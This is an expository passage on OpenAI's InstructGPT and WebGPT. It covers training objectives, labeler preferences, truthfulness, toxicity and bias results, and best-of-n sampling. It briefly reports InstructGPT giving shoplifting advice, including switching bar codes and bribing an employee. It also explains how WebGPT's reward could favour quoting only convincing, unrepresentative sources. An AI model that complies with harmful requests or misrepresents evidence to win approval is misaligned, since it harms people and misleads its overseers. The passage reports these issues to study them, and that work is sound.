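The first part is the usual reward minus the KL penalty, where x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, and π_SFT is the supervised model from which PPO started. In the second part, z is a text from GPT-3's original training data, and log π(z) is the log-likelihood that GPT-3 was first trained to maximize. Each update therefore pushes the policy toward answers that score well and toward predicting ordinary text. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining texts for every answer the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. Unless they specify otherwise, "InstructGPT" means a model trained this way.

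The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models when they were given solved examples in the prompt. On the first two tests, the score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. BLEU, the translation score, measures overlap with a human translation.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
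| DROP, questions that also need counting or arithmetic | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the most sensible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx recovered most of the losses here, but it did less well when the prompt contained no solved examples. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and PPO-ptx scored 15.2. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already lowered the score to 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause. Part of the drop may come from the style of the answers. The correct answers are often a number or a short phrase, and a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points for the extra words. Solved examples show the model the expected format, which would explain why the gap nearly closes when the prompt includes them.

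Strengthening the KL penalty, which also holds the policy close to where it started, worked less well than adding the pretraining term. When the researchers raised β to 2, a hundred times the usual value, in the smallest model, the performance losses on DROP and SQuADv2 remained and the answers' reward fell sharply. The pretraining term probably worked better because it covers all the other kinds of text on which GPT-3 had trained, whereas the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts.

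### What labelers preferred

In the main test, labelers compared how the models answered prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times as large.

GPT-3 works much better with a good prompt, so comparing it with InstructGPT without one could be unfair. Two of the researchers therefore competed to find text that would make GPT-3 follow a request when placed in front of it. Each spent an hour searching, and they chose the winning text by the reward model's scores. GPT-3 with this text still lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time. A longer search might have found a better prompt, but most users would not spend even an hour on one.

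The test prompts also favored InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. The researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got similar results, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

People preferred the small model's answers because it did what they asked, not because it knew more or reasoned better. On HellaSwag without solved examples, it chose the right continuation 55% of the time, compared with 78% for the full-size GPT-3. Labelers also found the InstructGPT models more likely to keep to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, and to write in a way suitable for a customer assistant.

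Other researchers had taught models to follow instructions without collecting new human judgments. FLAN and T0 are collections of public datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering, with an instruction added to each example. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Both versions performed about as well as GPT-3 when it was given the competition's winning prompt.

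This does not show that human feedback is better than public datasets in general, because InstructGPT had trained on requests from the same service that supplied the test prompts, and the judges included people whose preferences it had learned. Ouyang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the tasks. Public datasets mostly contain tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

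InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, though it included a caveat that there was no hard evidence. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect the model hedged because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Few training prompts contained a false assumption, which may be why the model accepted the one about socks.

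### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

For some tasks, such as summarizing an article, the answer should contain only information from the prompt. On customers' prompts for such tasks, labelers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

One of the published samples illustrates such errors. The prompt contains a news article about US unemployment and a request for two bullet points, one on a positive trend and one on a negative trend. GPT-3 continued the article with made-up statistics and a quotation from an economist. InstructGPT wrote the two bullet points, but the first suggested that job gains had recently increased, while the article said they had slowed. Even the labeler's demonstration contained a small error, giving the previous week's jobless claims as 860,000 instead of 866,000.

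The evidence on general knowledge is less clear. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. A model can score well on truth alone by always answering "I have no comment", so researchers also count the answers that are both true and informative. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gives such answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section, where they rely on human judgments, they call the improvement "small but significant".

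The two descriptions probably come from different measurements. When trained models graded the answers automatically, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% for GPT-3 to 69% for InstructGPT with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt. When the prompt also told the model to be careful and to decline to answer if unsure, the share rose only from 24% to 32%. In their acknowledgments, the researchers thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains, so the more modest description is safer. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

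Whether InstructGPT was more or less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the instruction. The researchers gave the models 5,000 sentence openings, many of them offensive, and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. When asked for a polite and respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the average scores were practically equal, at 0.234 for InstructGPT and 0.231 for GPT-3. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 only 0.285, because training had made InstructGPT better at following instructions.

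The tests for bias use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether the mechanic who has finished a repair is "he" or "she". The researchers used entropy to measure how strongly a model favored one sentence of each pair. An even split gives 1 bit, and a split of 80 to 20 gives 0.72. On the test with the mechanic, both GPT-3 and InstructGPT averaged about 0.74. When prompted to use respectful and unbiased language, GPT-3 moved closer to an even split (0.80) and InstructGPT moved further away (0.70). By this measure, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. But entropy doesn't measure which sentence a model favors, so a model that always chose the less stereotypical one would get the worst possible score. The researchers interpreted the results to mean that InstructGPT had become more certain of its choices, whether or not they were stereotypical.

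### What the training cost

Ouyang and colleagues report that training the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and PPO-ptx took 60, or 1.6% of GPT-3's total.

On customers' prompts, this small addition improved people's ratings more than making the model a hundred times larger did. The researchers concluded that, for uses like their customers', spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. The figures leave out the labelers' wages, but the researchers say that collecting the data also cost only a fraction of what GPT-3 had. OpenAI said it had trained the models available to customers from January 2022 on the same human feedback as those in the paper, but with a slightly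 different method.

### Helpful first, harmless later

While collecting the training data, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told labelers to usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Labelers were to make an exception when an answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or more harmful, and not about a subject like medicine or law.

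The second order was what they really cared about, but training for it would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, which they left for later. Whether an answer is harmful depends on where somebody uses it. Toxic sentences, for example, are useful for training a filter against them. They also feared that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocent requests.

The effect is visible in the models' responses to a prompt asking how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with more questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT said that no method was guaranteed and then gave advice, such as switching bar codes or bribing an employee. GPT-3 was harmless here only because it failed to follow the instruction. Ouyang and colleagues say the greatest limitation of their models may be that they usually do what the user asks, even when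 this could cause harm.

The labelers judged InstructGPT by a different standard from the one used in its training data, so its lower rate of invented content is not just the result of training for the test. A model trained to put truthfulness first might have done even better.

### Whose preferences the model learned

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to produce the demonstrations and rankings. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts, and OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its researchers roughly 75% of the time or more. It also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, because it could not legally hire by demographic group.

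Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About three quarters were under 35 and none were over 64. There were roughly equal numbers of men and women, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, with 22% each, followed by American with 17%.

Labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person label each prompt, so the data rarely showed where others would have disagreed. The reward model gives each answer a single score, which is a compromise between labelers' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues thought this could sometimes be wrong. If a text mainly affects a minority group, for instance, the views of labelers from that group should perhaps count for more.

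The researchers tested in two ways whether the models had merely learned the tastes of these particular labelers. In the first test, new labelers who had neither produced training data nor gone through the screening preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. The new labelers agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more often than the original ones. In the second test, the researchers divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on.

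Both results are good evidence that the method did not depend on a few individuals. They are much weaker evidence about other populations, because the new labelers came from the same two companies and the five groups came from the same team. In addition, nearly everybody would prefer an answer over a list of further questions. The tests were not designed to detect differences over politics, religion or manners.

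The researchers also influenced the model, by writing the labelers' instructions and answering their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Schulman described fine-tuning as narrowing a model from all the styles on the internet to one, and said that the instructions determine which. He said some instructions will lead to a style that is safe, not too controversial and "a bit corporate".

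Customers influenced the result because the model was trained on their prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, so the group was skewed toward people in their networks. A customer's interests can also differ from those of the people who use its product. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people talking as long as possible. Labelers saw only the prompt and had to guess what its writer wanted.

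Ouyang and colleagues wanted to show that the technique could align a model with a specific group for a specific use. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. Lowe said in the Arize interview that OpenAI did not want to be a "moral dictator", and he expected the question of whose values to follow to become difficult.

### How other groups' preferences differ

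Later studies tested how much the choice of labelers matters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. People who rated the same answer gave different ratings in 85% of cases, though this counts differences as small as a 4 versus a 5 on a five-point scale.

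The researchers then fine-tuned seven models separately on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings improved by 5.0 percentage points more in emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's changed toxicity by 3.4 points. These gaps are real but modest, and people within each group also disagreed a lot. The method of combining the ratings had a larger effect. Toxicity fell by about 53% more when Ali and colleagues kept every rating than when they used only the majority's view.

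It is harder to say which groups' opinions a trained model most closely matches. A 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, cited in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), found that RLHF moved models toward the opinions of liberal, wealthier and more educated Americans and away from those of older and religious people. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined reward models directly by having seven openly available ones score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys.

 

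The models differed in how well they matched the public overall, but the order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, tended to be the same. On average, the models came closest to people from the South with less formal education.

This finding seems to contradict the earlier one, possibly because the two studies measured different things. Santurkar and colleagues looked at the answers of finished language models, while Elle looked at the scores of reward models that other developers had trained on other data. Neither tested the reward model behind InstructGPT. Together, the studies suggest that a reward model favors some groups' opinions, but that nobody can assume in advance which groups.

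InstructGPT's labelers disagreed on 27% of comparisons, and these disagreements could reflect mistakes, real differences in values and near-random choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that RLHF treats every choice as expressing a preference, although some people may have had no view until asked. More labelers would help to average out the mistakes but would not settle the differences in values.

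How representative labelers need to be depends on what their judgments are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes one view on which labelers have authority of their own, as a kind of "mini-legislature" for the community, and should therefore be a randomly chosen and representative group. OpenAI's contractors were not such a group, since the company had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. Their views largely matched OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out the intended behavior, and the company changed some points on which they differed.

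Even a perfectly representative group can choose only among the answers it sees. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that a comparison doesn't record why someone chose an answer or how strongly they preferred it, and gives people no way to ask for an answer that isn't offered. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how serious this limitation is by showing 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday prompts, each with several answers written to reflect different values. For instance, someone grieving might prefer comfort that refers to faith or comfort that does not.

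People's choices varied widely within every country. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, and nearly all the answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression. The answers covered only 41% of the range of people's preferences. Just 15% of sets of four answers from the same model contained one that reflected traditional values, so labelers who wanted such an answer could seldom choose it. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

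## WebGPT: how a language model was trained to use a browser

InstructGPT did what a prompt asked far more often than GPT-3, but it still answered from its parameters alone. WebGPT, another OpenAI project from the same period, gave GPT-3 a way to look things up. OpenAI had worked on browser use before GPT-3. Schulman said on TalkRL that an early project called World of Bits had tried to train programs to do small tasks in a web browser, such as finding the address of a building. Those programs worked from the pixels on the screen, with poor results, and OpenAI dropped the project for several years. Language models made browser use feasible because most of the information on a web page is text.

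The WebGPT project began with trivia questions from TriviaQA. Web search easily raised accuracy on these, so the team moved on to questions that need a paragraph or more to answer. Most of these came from ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations of anything from history to current events. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe fine-tuning GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters to research and answer such questions.

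### A search engine in place of a trained retriever

Several earlier systems had trained the retriever, the part that finds relevant documents. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, turned a question x and every passage z in a collection such as Wikipedia into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and looked for the passages whose vectors v(z) best matched the question's vector v(x). The probability of choosing a passage, and the resulting probability of an answer y, are

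p(z|x) ∝ exp(v(z) · v(x))

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, z) · p(z|x)

where the sum runs over the passages. Both formulas change smoothly with the parameters, so training can calculate how a small change in a vector would affect the probability of the correct answer. A passage's match with the question improves if the passage makes the correct answer more likely than the average passage does. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 on average, but 0.6 when it has one particular passage. Training then makes the model more likely to retrieve that passage for that question.

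These changes put the stored vectors out of date, so Guu and colleagues recomputed them for the whole collection every several hundred steps while training on general text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues avoided this recomputation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (RAG, 2020). They kept the passages' vectors fixed and trained only the network that encodes the question and the one that writes the answer.

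Nakano and colleagues used Microsoft's Bing for the searching, since it already covered a vast number of up-to-date pages. They could then concentrate on teaching a model to use a search engine, which people do well and a model can imitate. The drawback is that nobody can calculate how a small change to the model's parameters would alter Bing's results, so the model has to learn from examples or by trial and error. But a record of searches and clicks is much easier to inspect than a search that works by comparing vectors.

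Facebook's *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (2021) described a chatbot that used a real search engine some months before WebGPT. WebGPT could also open the pages it found, follow links and choose passages to quote, and its developers trained it on human judgments of the finished answers.

### The text browser

At each step, the software gives the model a written summary of the browser's current state, and the model responds with one command.

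| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search *query* | Sends the query to Bing and shows a page of results |
| Clicked on link *number* | Opens that link |
| Find in page: *text* | Scrolls to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote: *text* | Saves the text as a reference, if it appears on the current page |
| Scrolled down *1, 2 or 3* | Moves down the page that many times |
| Scrolled up *1, 2 or 3* | Moves up the page that many times |
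| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answering phase |
| End: Nonsense, or End: Controversial | Stops browsing without an answer |

If the model writes anything other than a valid command, nothing happens, but the attempt still counts toward the maximum number of actions. The software reduces each page to plain text, with a short label in place of each image, and also converts PDF files to text. The browser has no command for filling in a form.

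The software saves a quote only if it finds the same words on the page, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. This check prevents WebGPT from inventing quotations, but its answers can still misrepresent a source or rely on a bad one.

At each step, the model's input contains only the latest summary, not the earlier pages and commands. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens could not have held dozens of web pages anyway. The summary includes a list of past actions and the quotes saved so far, which are the model's only record of what it has done. If the model leaves a page without quoting a useful fact, it has to return to that page to recover the fact.

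Browsing ends when the model issues an end command, uses up its allowed actions, or reaches a limit on the total length of its quotes. If it has saved at least one quote, the answering phase begins. The model receives only the question and the numbered quotes, each with the title and domain of its page, and writes an answer that cites them by number.

The questions came from Reddit, so a model with web access could have found the original discussion and copied the top answer. To prevent this, the software removed all search results and links to Reddit or Quora, another question-and-answer site. Copies of a discussion also appear on other sites, so the software showed an error message in place of any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the dataset's reference answer.

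### From a question to a cited answer

Nakano and colleagues published the summary from the middle of one session. The question is how to train the crows in a neighborhood to bring gifts. The four actions so far are a search for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", a click on a birdwatching blog, a quote from the blog, and a return to the search results. The quote describes crows and their relatives as the only animals "known to give gifts to humans". The summary contains the question, this quote, the four actions, the visible part of the results page, and the number of actions left (96).

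The rest of the session is an invented example. The model writes the command to open the first result, a guide to making friends with crows, and receives a new summary showing that page and 95 remaining actions. It writes "Find in page: peanuts", which brings up advice to put out peanuts at the same time every day. It quotes the advice and writes "End: Answer".

In the answering phase, the model has the question and the two quotes. It might write that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give people gifts, citing the blog, and suggest starting by offering peanuts at a regular time, citing the guide. If the guide also warned against startling the birds, the model could not rely on that warning unless it had quoted the passage.

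One of the published answers shows how closely the model could follow its quotes. For a randomly chosen test question about why people decided that certain words were "bad", the 175-billion-parameter model collected five quotes, three of them from one Vermont Public Radio page. It answered that most of these words have to do with "parts of life that we don't like talking about in public". In the quote it cites, a cognitive scientist says almost the same thing, with "our lives" in place of "life". The answer cites only two of the five quotes, and one of the others only introduces the scientist and his book. The top-voted answer on Reddit just recommended a podcast about swearing.

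### 6,209 demonstrations

GPT-3 could not use this browser without further training, because it did not know the format of the commands. It had also seen few examples of this kind of work. Schulman pointed out that the web has many finished essays and conversations but little text that records how somebody carried out a process step by step. Starting with trial and error would have been slow, because a model that writes mostly invalid commands almost never reaches an answer that could earn a reward.

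OpenAI had people answer questions in a graphical version of the model's browser. It had buttons and gave them essentially the same information and actions as the model, but it did not list their past actions, since people can remember what they have just done. People also scrolled one step at a time, and the researchers merged repeated scrolls into the longer ones available to the model.

The researchers then collected comparisons between pairs of answers, nearly all written by models. They added a few questions from other sources for variety.

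| Source of the questions | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | 5,711 | 21,068 |
| TriviaQA | 143 | 134 |
| School science questions | 126 | 161 |
| Requests to fact-check a model's answer to an ELI5 question | 67 | 185 |
| Written by people trying out the model | 162 | 0 |
| Total | 6,209 | 21,548 |

A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10, so the whole dataset took roughly 5,100 hours of work, more than two thirds of it on comparisons.

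Ten contractors from Upwork provided about a quarter of the data, and 46 from the data company Surge AI provided the rest. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. OpenAI checked their work during a paid trial of a few hours and paid them by the hour. In surveys of those who had completed at least 32 tasks, the vast majority said they enjoyed the work and found the pay fair, though a significant minority found it repetitive.

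The five most productive contractors supplied about half of the data. If they also worked half of the hours, each worked around 500. With that much practice, they probably became skilled and consistent, but the model's training also depended heavily on five people's judgment of what makes a good answer. Labelers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons and with the researchers on 74%, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement. These rates are close to those for the summaries and for InstructGPT, even though the WebGPT labelers had a much longer procedure to follow.

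### How labelers compared two answers

A labeler first read the question and could flag it if it made no sense or should not be answered. The labeler then read the first answer with its quotes, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well the sources supported each claim and how relevant the claim was to the question. After doing the same for the second answer, the labeler compared the two on several points, including unsupported claims, irrelevant material and coherence, and finally on overall usefulness. Each comparison had five options, from "A much better" to "B much better".

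The instructions left this final rating to the labeler's judgment but suggested an order of priority: unsupported information, whether the answer addressed the core of the question, additional helpful information, coherence and correct citations, and finally the amount of irrelevant material. For most of the project, labelers had to complete the full procedure in only one task out of ten and could go straight to the final rating in the others.

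### Support instead of truth

The labelers judged whether each claim in an answer was supported. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source among the quotes backed it up or if it was common knowledge. The labelers did not have to find out whether the answer was true or do any research of their own.

The claim that crows and their relatives are the only animals that give people gifts shows the difference. A cat owner who has found a dead mouse on the doormat might doubt it. To settle whether it is true, a labeler would have to decide what counts as a gift and read about animal behavior, and two careful people could reach different conclusions. WebGPT's labelers only had to check that the quote contained the claim and decide how far to trust its source, a birdwatching blog. This takes a few minutes, and different labelers are more likely to agree.

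Nakano and colleagues considered supporting quotes essential to their method. Without them, labelers would have had to check claims that can be technical, subjective or vague, and the model would have been trained on any errors they made. Schulman said that the labelers did not necessarily know anything about the topics, so judging such detailed answers would have been very hard without citations. The quotes also let users check an answer for themselves.

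The method moves some of the difficulty to the choice of sources. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had made difficult judgment calls about what makes a source reliable and which claims are obvious enough to need no support. Nakano and colleagues did not expect everyone to agree with these decisions, and they doubted that the model had picked up much of the nuance in their instructions.

A more serious weakness is that labelers saw only the evidence the model quoted. If nine sources contradict a claim and one supports it, a model can quote only that one, and the labeler will find the claim well supported. Training on such judgments rewards a model for picking sources that labelers find convincing, even when those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole. OpenAI expected this problem to grow as models became more capable and concluded that citations would eventually not be enough.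 It hoped to reduce the problem with debate, in which models find evidence for and against a claim and present both to the person judging the answer.

Despite the long comparison procedure, the researchers trained only on the final rating. They merged "much better" with "better", so each label recorded either a win for one answer or a tie. They also tried having the reward model predict some of the other ratings, but this did not make it significantly more accurate. Schulman called this frustrating, since a comparison that might take half an hour yielded only "one bit of information". By that count, about 3,600 hours of comparisons produced less than three kilobytes of labels. The rest of the procedure may still have helped by making labelers read carefully before they chose.

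### Behavior cloning and the reward model

WebGPT's training had the same structure as that of the summarization models and InstructGPT. Nakano and colleagues used separate sets of questions for the demonstrations, the reward model and reinforcement learning.

The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning, which they call behavior cloning. Each step of a demonstration pairs a summary of the browser's state with the command the person issued, and the model learns to predict the command from the summary. In the crow session, it would learn to produce the search query from the question alone, then the click from the page of results, and so on. At the final step, it learns to write the person's answer from the question and the quotes. As with InstructGPT, the researchers used the reward model's scores to choose how many passes to make through the data.

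The researchers built the reward model from this fine-tuned model, as in the summarization work, but it scores an answer together with the question and the quotes. It trained on about 16,000 comparisons with the same preference loss as before, and the researchers kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. For ties, they counted each answer as the winner half the time. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

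loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and it rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1 point. Training on ties therefore moves the scores of equally good answers closer together.

The reward model does not receive the language model's searches or the pages it visited but did not quote. Two sessions that end with the same quotes and answer therefore get the same score, even if one went straight to the right page and the other visited twenty other pages first.

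### PPO over a whole session

For reinforcement learning, the researchers treated the browsing and the answer together as one episode, the unit that earns a reward. The policy started from the behavior-cloned model, and PPO updated it to increase

R = r(question, quotes, answer) − β Σ log [π(token) / π_BC(token)]

The reward model gives its score r only at the end of the episode. The sum is the usual KL penalty, with the behavior-cloned model, π_BC, as the starting point. It covers every token the policy writes, in both its commands and its answer, and the coefficient β was 0.02. Here, the penalty also keeps the policy close to a model that can already write valid commands.

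A single score at the end of an episode gives little information about which steps helped or hurt. If an answer about crows scores badly, the model may have searched poorly, quoted the wrong passage, or written the answer badly. The researchers found that differences in answering explained slightly more of the variation in scores than differences in browsing, although answering takes far fewer steps. They therefore followed each full episode with 15 more in which the model only wrote a new answer from the same quotes. Because all 16 answers share their quotes, the differences between their scores come from the writing. The change roughly halved the number of episodes needed to reach a given level of performance.

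Ninety percent of the questions in this stage came from ELI5 and the rest from TriviaQA. The software set a random limit of 20 to 100 browsing actions for each episode. Each round of PPO covered 65,536 actions and took several hours, mainly because the policy browsed so much. The researchers stopped training the largest model after 18 rounds, when its KL divergence from the behavior-cloned model had reached about 12 per episode.

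### Best-of-n sampling

The researchers also used best-of-n sampling, the alternative to PPO from the summarization work. WebGPT answers the same question n times, browsing separately each time, and the software keeps the highest-scoring answer. With n = 64 and a limit of 100 actions per attempt, a single question can take up to 6,400 browsing actions. The system can therefore try many more websites and choose among the results after seeing what each attempt found. This is a considerable advantage because it is hard to predict from a search result whether a page will be useful.

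Nakano and colleagues call the method, which leaves WebGPT's parameters unchanged, "rejection sampling". The term has since acquired another meaning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert uses it for a common form of fine-tuning, in which developers select high-scoring answers and then train the model on them.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) explains how to measure the strength of this selection with the same KL divergence that limits PPO. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. For one random attempt, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n attempts falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. For the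 best of n attempts, log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives about 0.6 for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. Best-of-n makes even the highest-scoring answer at most n times as likely as before, or 64 times for best-of-64, so an answer that the model would almost never write remains rare.

Because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, strong selection quickly becomes impractical. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 before the answers started to get worse. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 attempts per question to reach the same divergence. For small amounts of optimization, however, best-of-n tends to improve answers more than reinforcement learning does at the same KL divergence.

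To find a good value of n, the researchers needed to know how the quality of the selected answers changed with n. Generating a new batch of 64 attempts for every measurement would have wasted most of the answers. Instead, they sampled N answers to a question once and averaged over every possible group of n. If the answers are in order from the lowest score to the highest, the one in position i wins in a fraction

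C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

of the groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, there are six pairs. The best answer wins three of them, the second-best two and the third-best one. A second reward model, trained on separate data, then scored the winners, because the first would have overrated answers that it had itself selected.

The researchers used these estimates to look for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more attempts. They chose 4 attempts for the 760-million-parameter model, 16 for the 13-billion one and 64 for the 175-billion one. These three systems, called the WebGPT models in the paper, used behavior cloning and best-of-n but not PPO, because reinforcement learning had added little when combined with best-of-n.

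## WebGPT's results: what browsing and human feedback each added

Nakano and colleagues tested how good WebGPT's answers were and, in separate experiments, how much each training method contributed.

### WebGPT against its own demonstrators

In the first test, labelers compared WebGPT's answers to ELI5 questions with answers demonstrators had written using the same browser. The labelers saw the quotes behind both answers and followed the same long procedure as for the training comparisons. The largest model returned the best of 64 attempts at each question, and labelers preferred its answers 56% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

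A perfect imitation of the demonstrators would score 50%, because labelers would have no reason to favor either side. Nakano and colleagues took the higher score as a sign that human feedback was essential. They acknowledged that imitation alone might exceed 50% if the model behaved more consistently than the people it copied. For instance, a model that learns what demonstrators usually do might forget citations less often than they do.

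The demonstrators still wrote more coherent answers than the WebGPT models as a group. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed judgments of all three model sizes together, excluding ties. Labelers preferred the demonstrator's answer 61% of the time, so the smaller models must have done much worse than the largest. They found the demonstrator's answer more coherent 70% of the time but more factually accurate only 52% of the time.

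### WebGPT against Reddit

Labelers in the first test had detailed instructions about what makes a good answer, and ordinary readers may want something else. Nakano and colleagues therefore ran a second test against the highest-voted answers on Reddit. They removed the citations and quotes from WebGPT's answers, since Reddit answers seldom have any, and hired new contractors who did not know the detailed instructions. They asked these contractors only to judge which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more useful overall, and to check doubtful claims with a search engine. The contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time.

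*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) describes an earlier model, much smaller than WebGPT, that was trained to write answers from Wikipedia passages. People preferred its answers to Reddit answers only 23% of the time. The model hardly used the passages, and when the researchers replaced them with random ones, people liked the answers about as much as before. The researchers also found that at least 81% of the questions in one ELI5 test set had a paraphrase in the training set, so a model could often do well from memory.

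Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% preference for WebGPT over human demonstrators more meaningful than the 69% preference over Reddit answers. The Reddit comparison left out references, which made facts hard to check even with a search engine, and its short instructions left it unclear what the contractors based their choices on. The contractors could still notice that WebGPT's style differed from Reddit's, and they were told not to open links, which may have counted against Reddit answers that relied on them. People on the forum also want original, simplified explanations, but the researchers had not asked labelers to reward these, and many questions there get only a few low-effort replies.

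A later study gives further reason for caution, since it found that a model without a browser could also beat Reddit users' answers. Xu and colleagues hired 13 specialists in seven fields to judge answers to newer Reddit questions. On average, the specialists preferred answers from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, to highly voted human answers 61.8% of the time. The figure was 90% in economics and law but only 24% in history, where the questions were longer and more complex. The judges and questions differed from those in WebGPT's test.

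Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023) retested OpenAI's published answers in *WebGLM*. For each of 200 questions, evaluators ranked several systems' answers and a human-written one, all without citation marks. The largest WebGPT model beat the human answer 45% of the time, compared with only 18% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Together with the 56% from the first test, this suggests that the largest model was roughly on a par with people, and that the 69% against Reddit answers partly reflects how weak many of those answers are.

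### Popular misconceptions

The researchers also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed it to measure imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that the training objective encourages. If many people write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a model that predicts human text well will write it too.

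Non-imitative falsehoods occur when a model fails at its training objective. For example, when Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 to multiply 1,241 by 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. Better text prediction should make such mistakes rarer, but it can make imitative falsehoods more common. In their tests, the largest models were generally the least truthful.

The table shows how people judged full answers. The GPT-3 prompt included an instruction to be careful, and the person in the last row could use the internet.

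| | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 58% | 21% |
| WebGPT, 175 billion parameters, best of 64 | 75% | 54% |
| Person | 94% | 87% |

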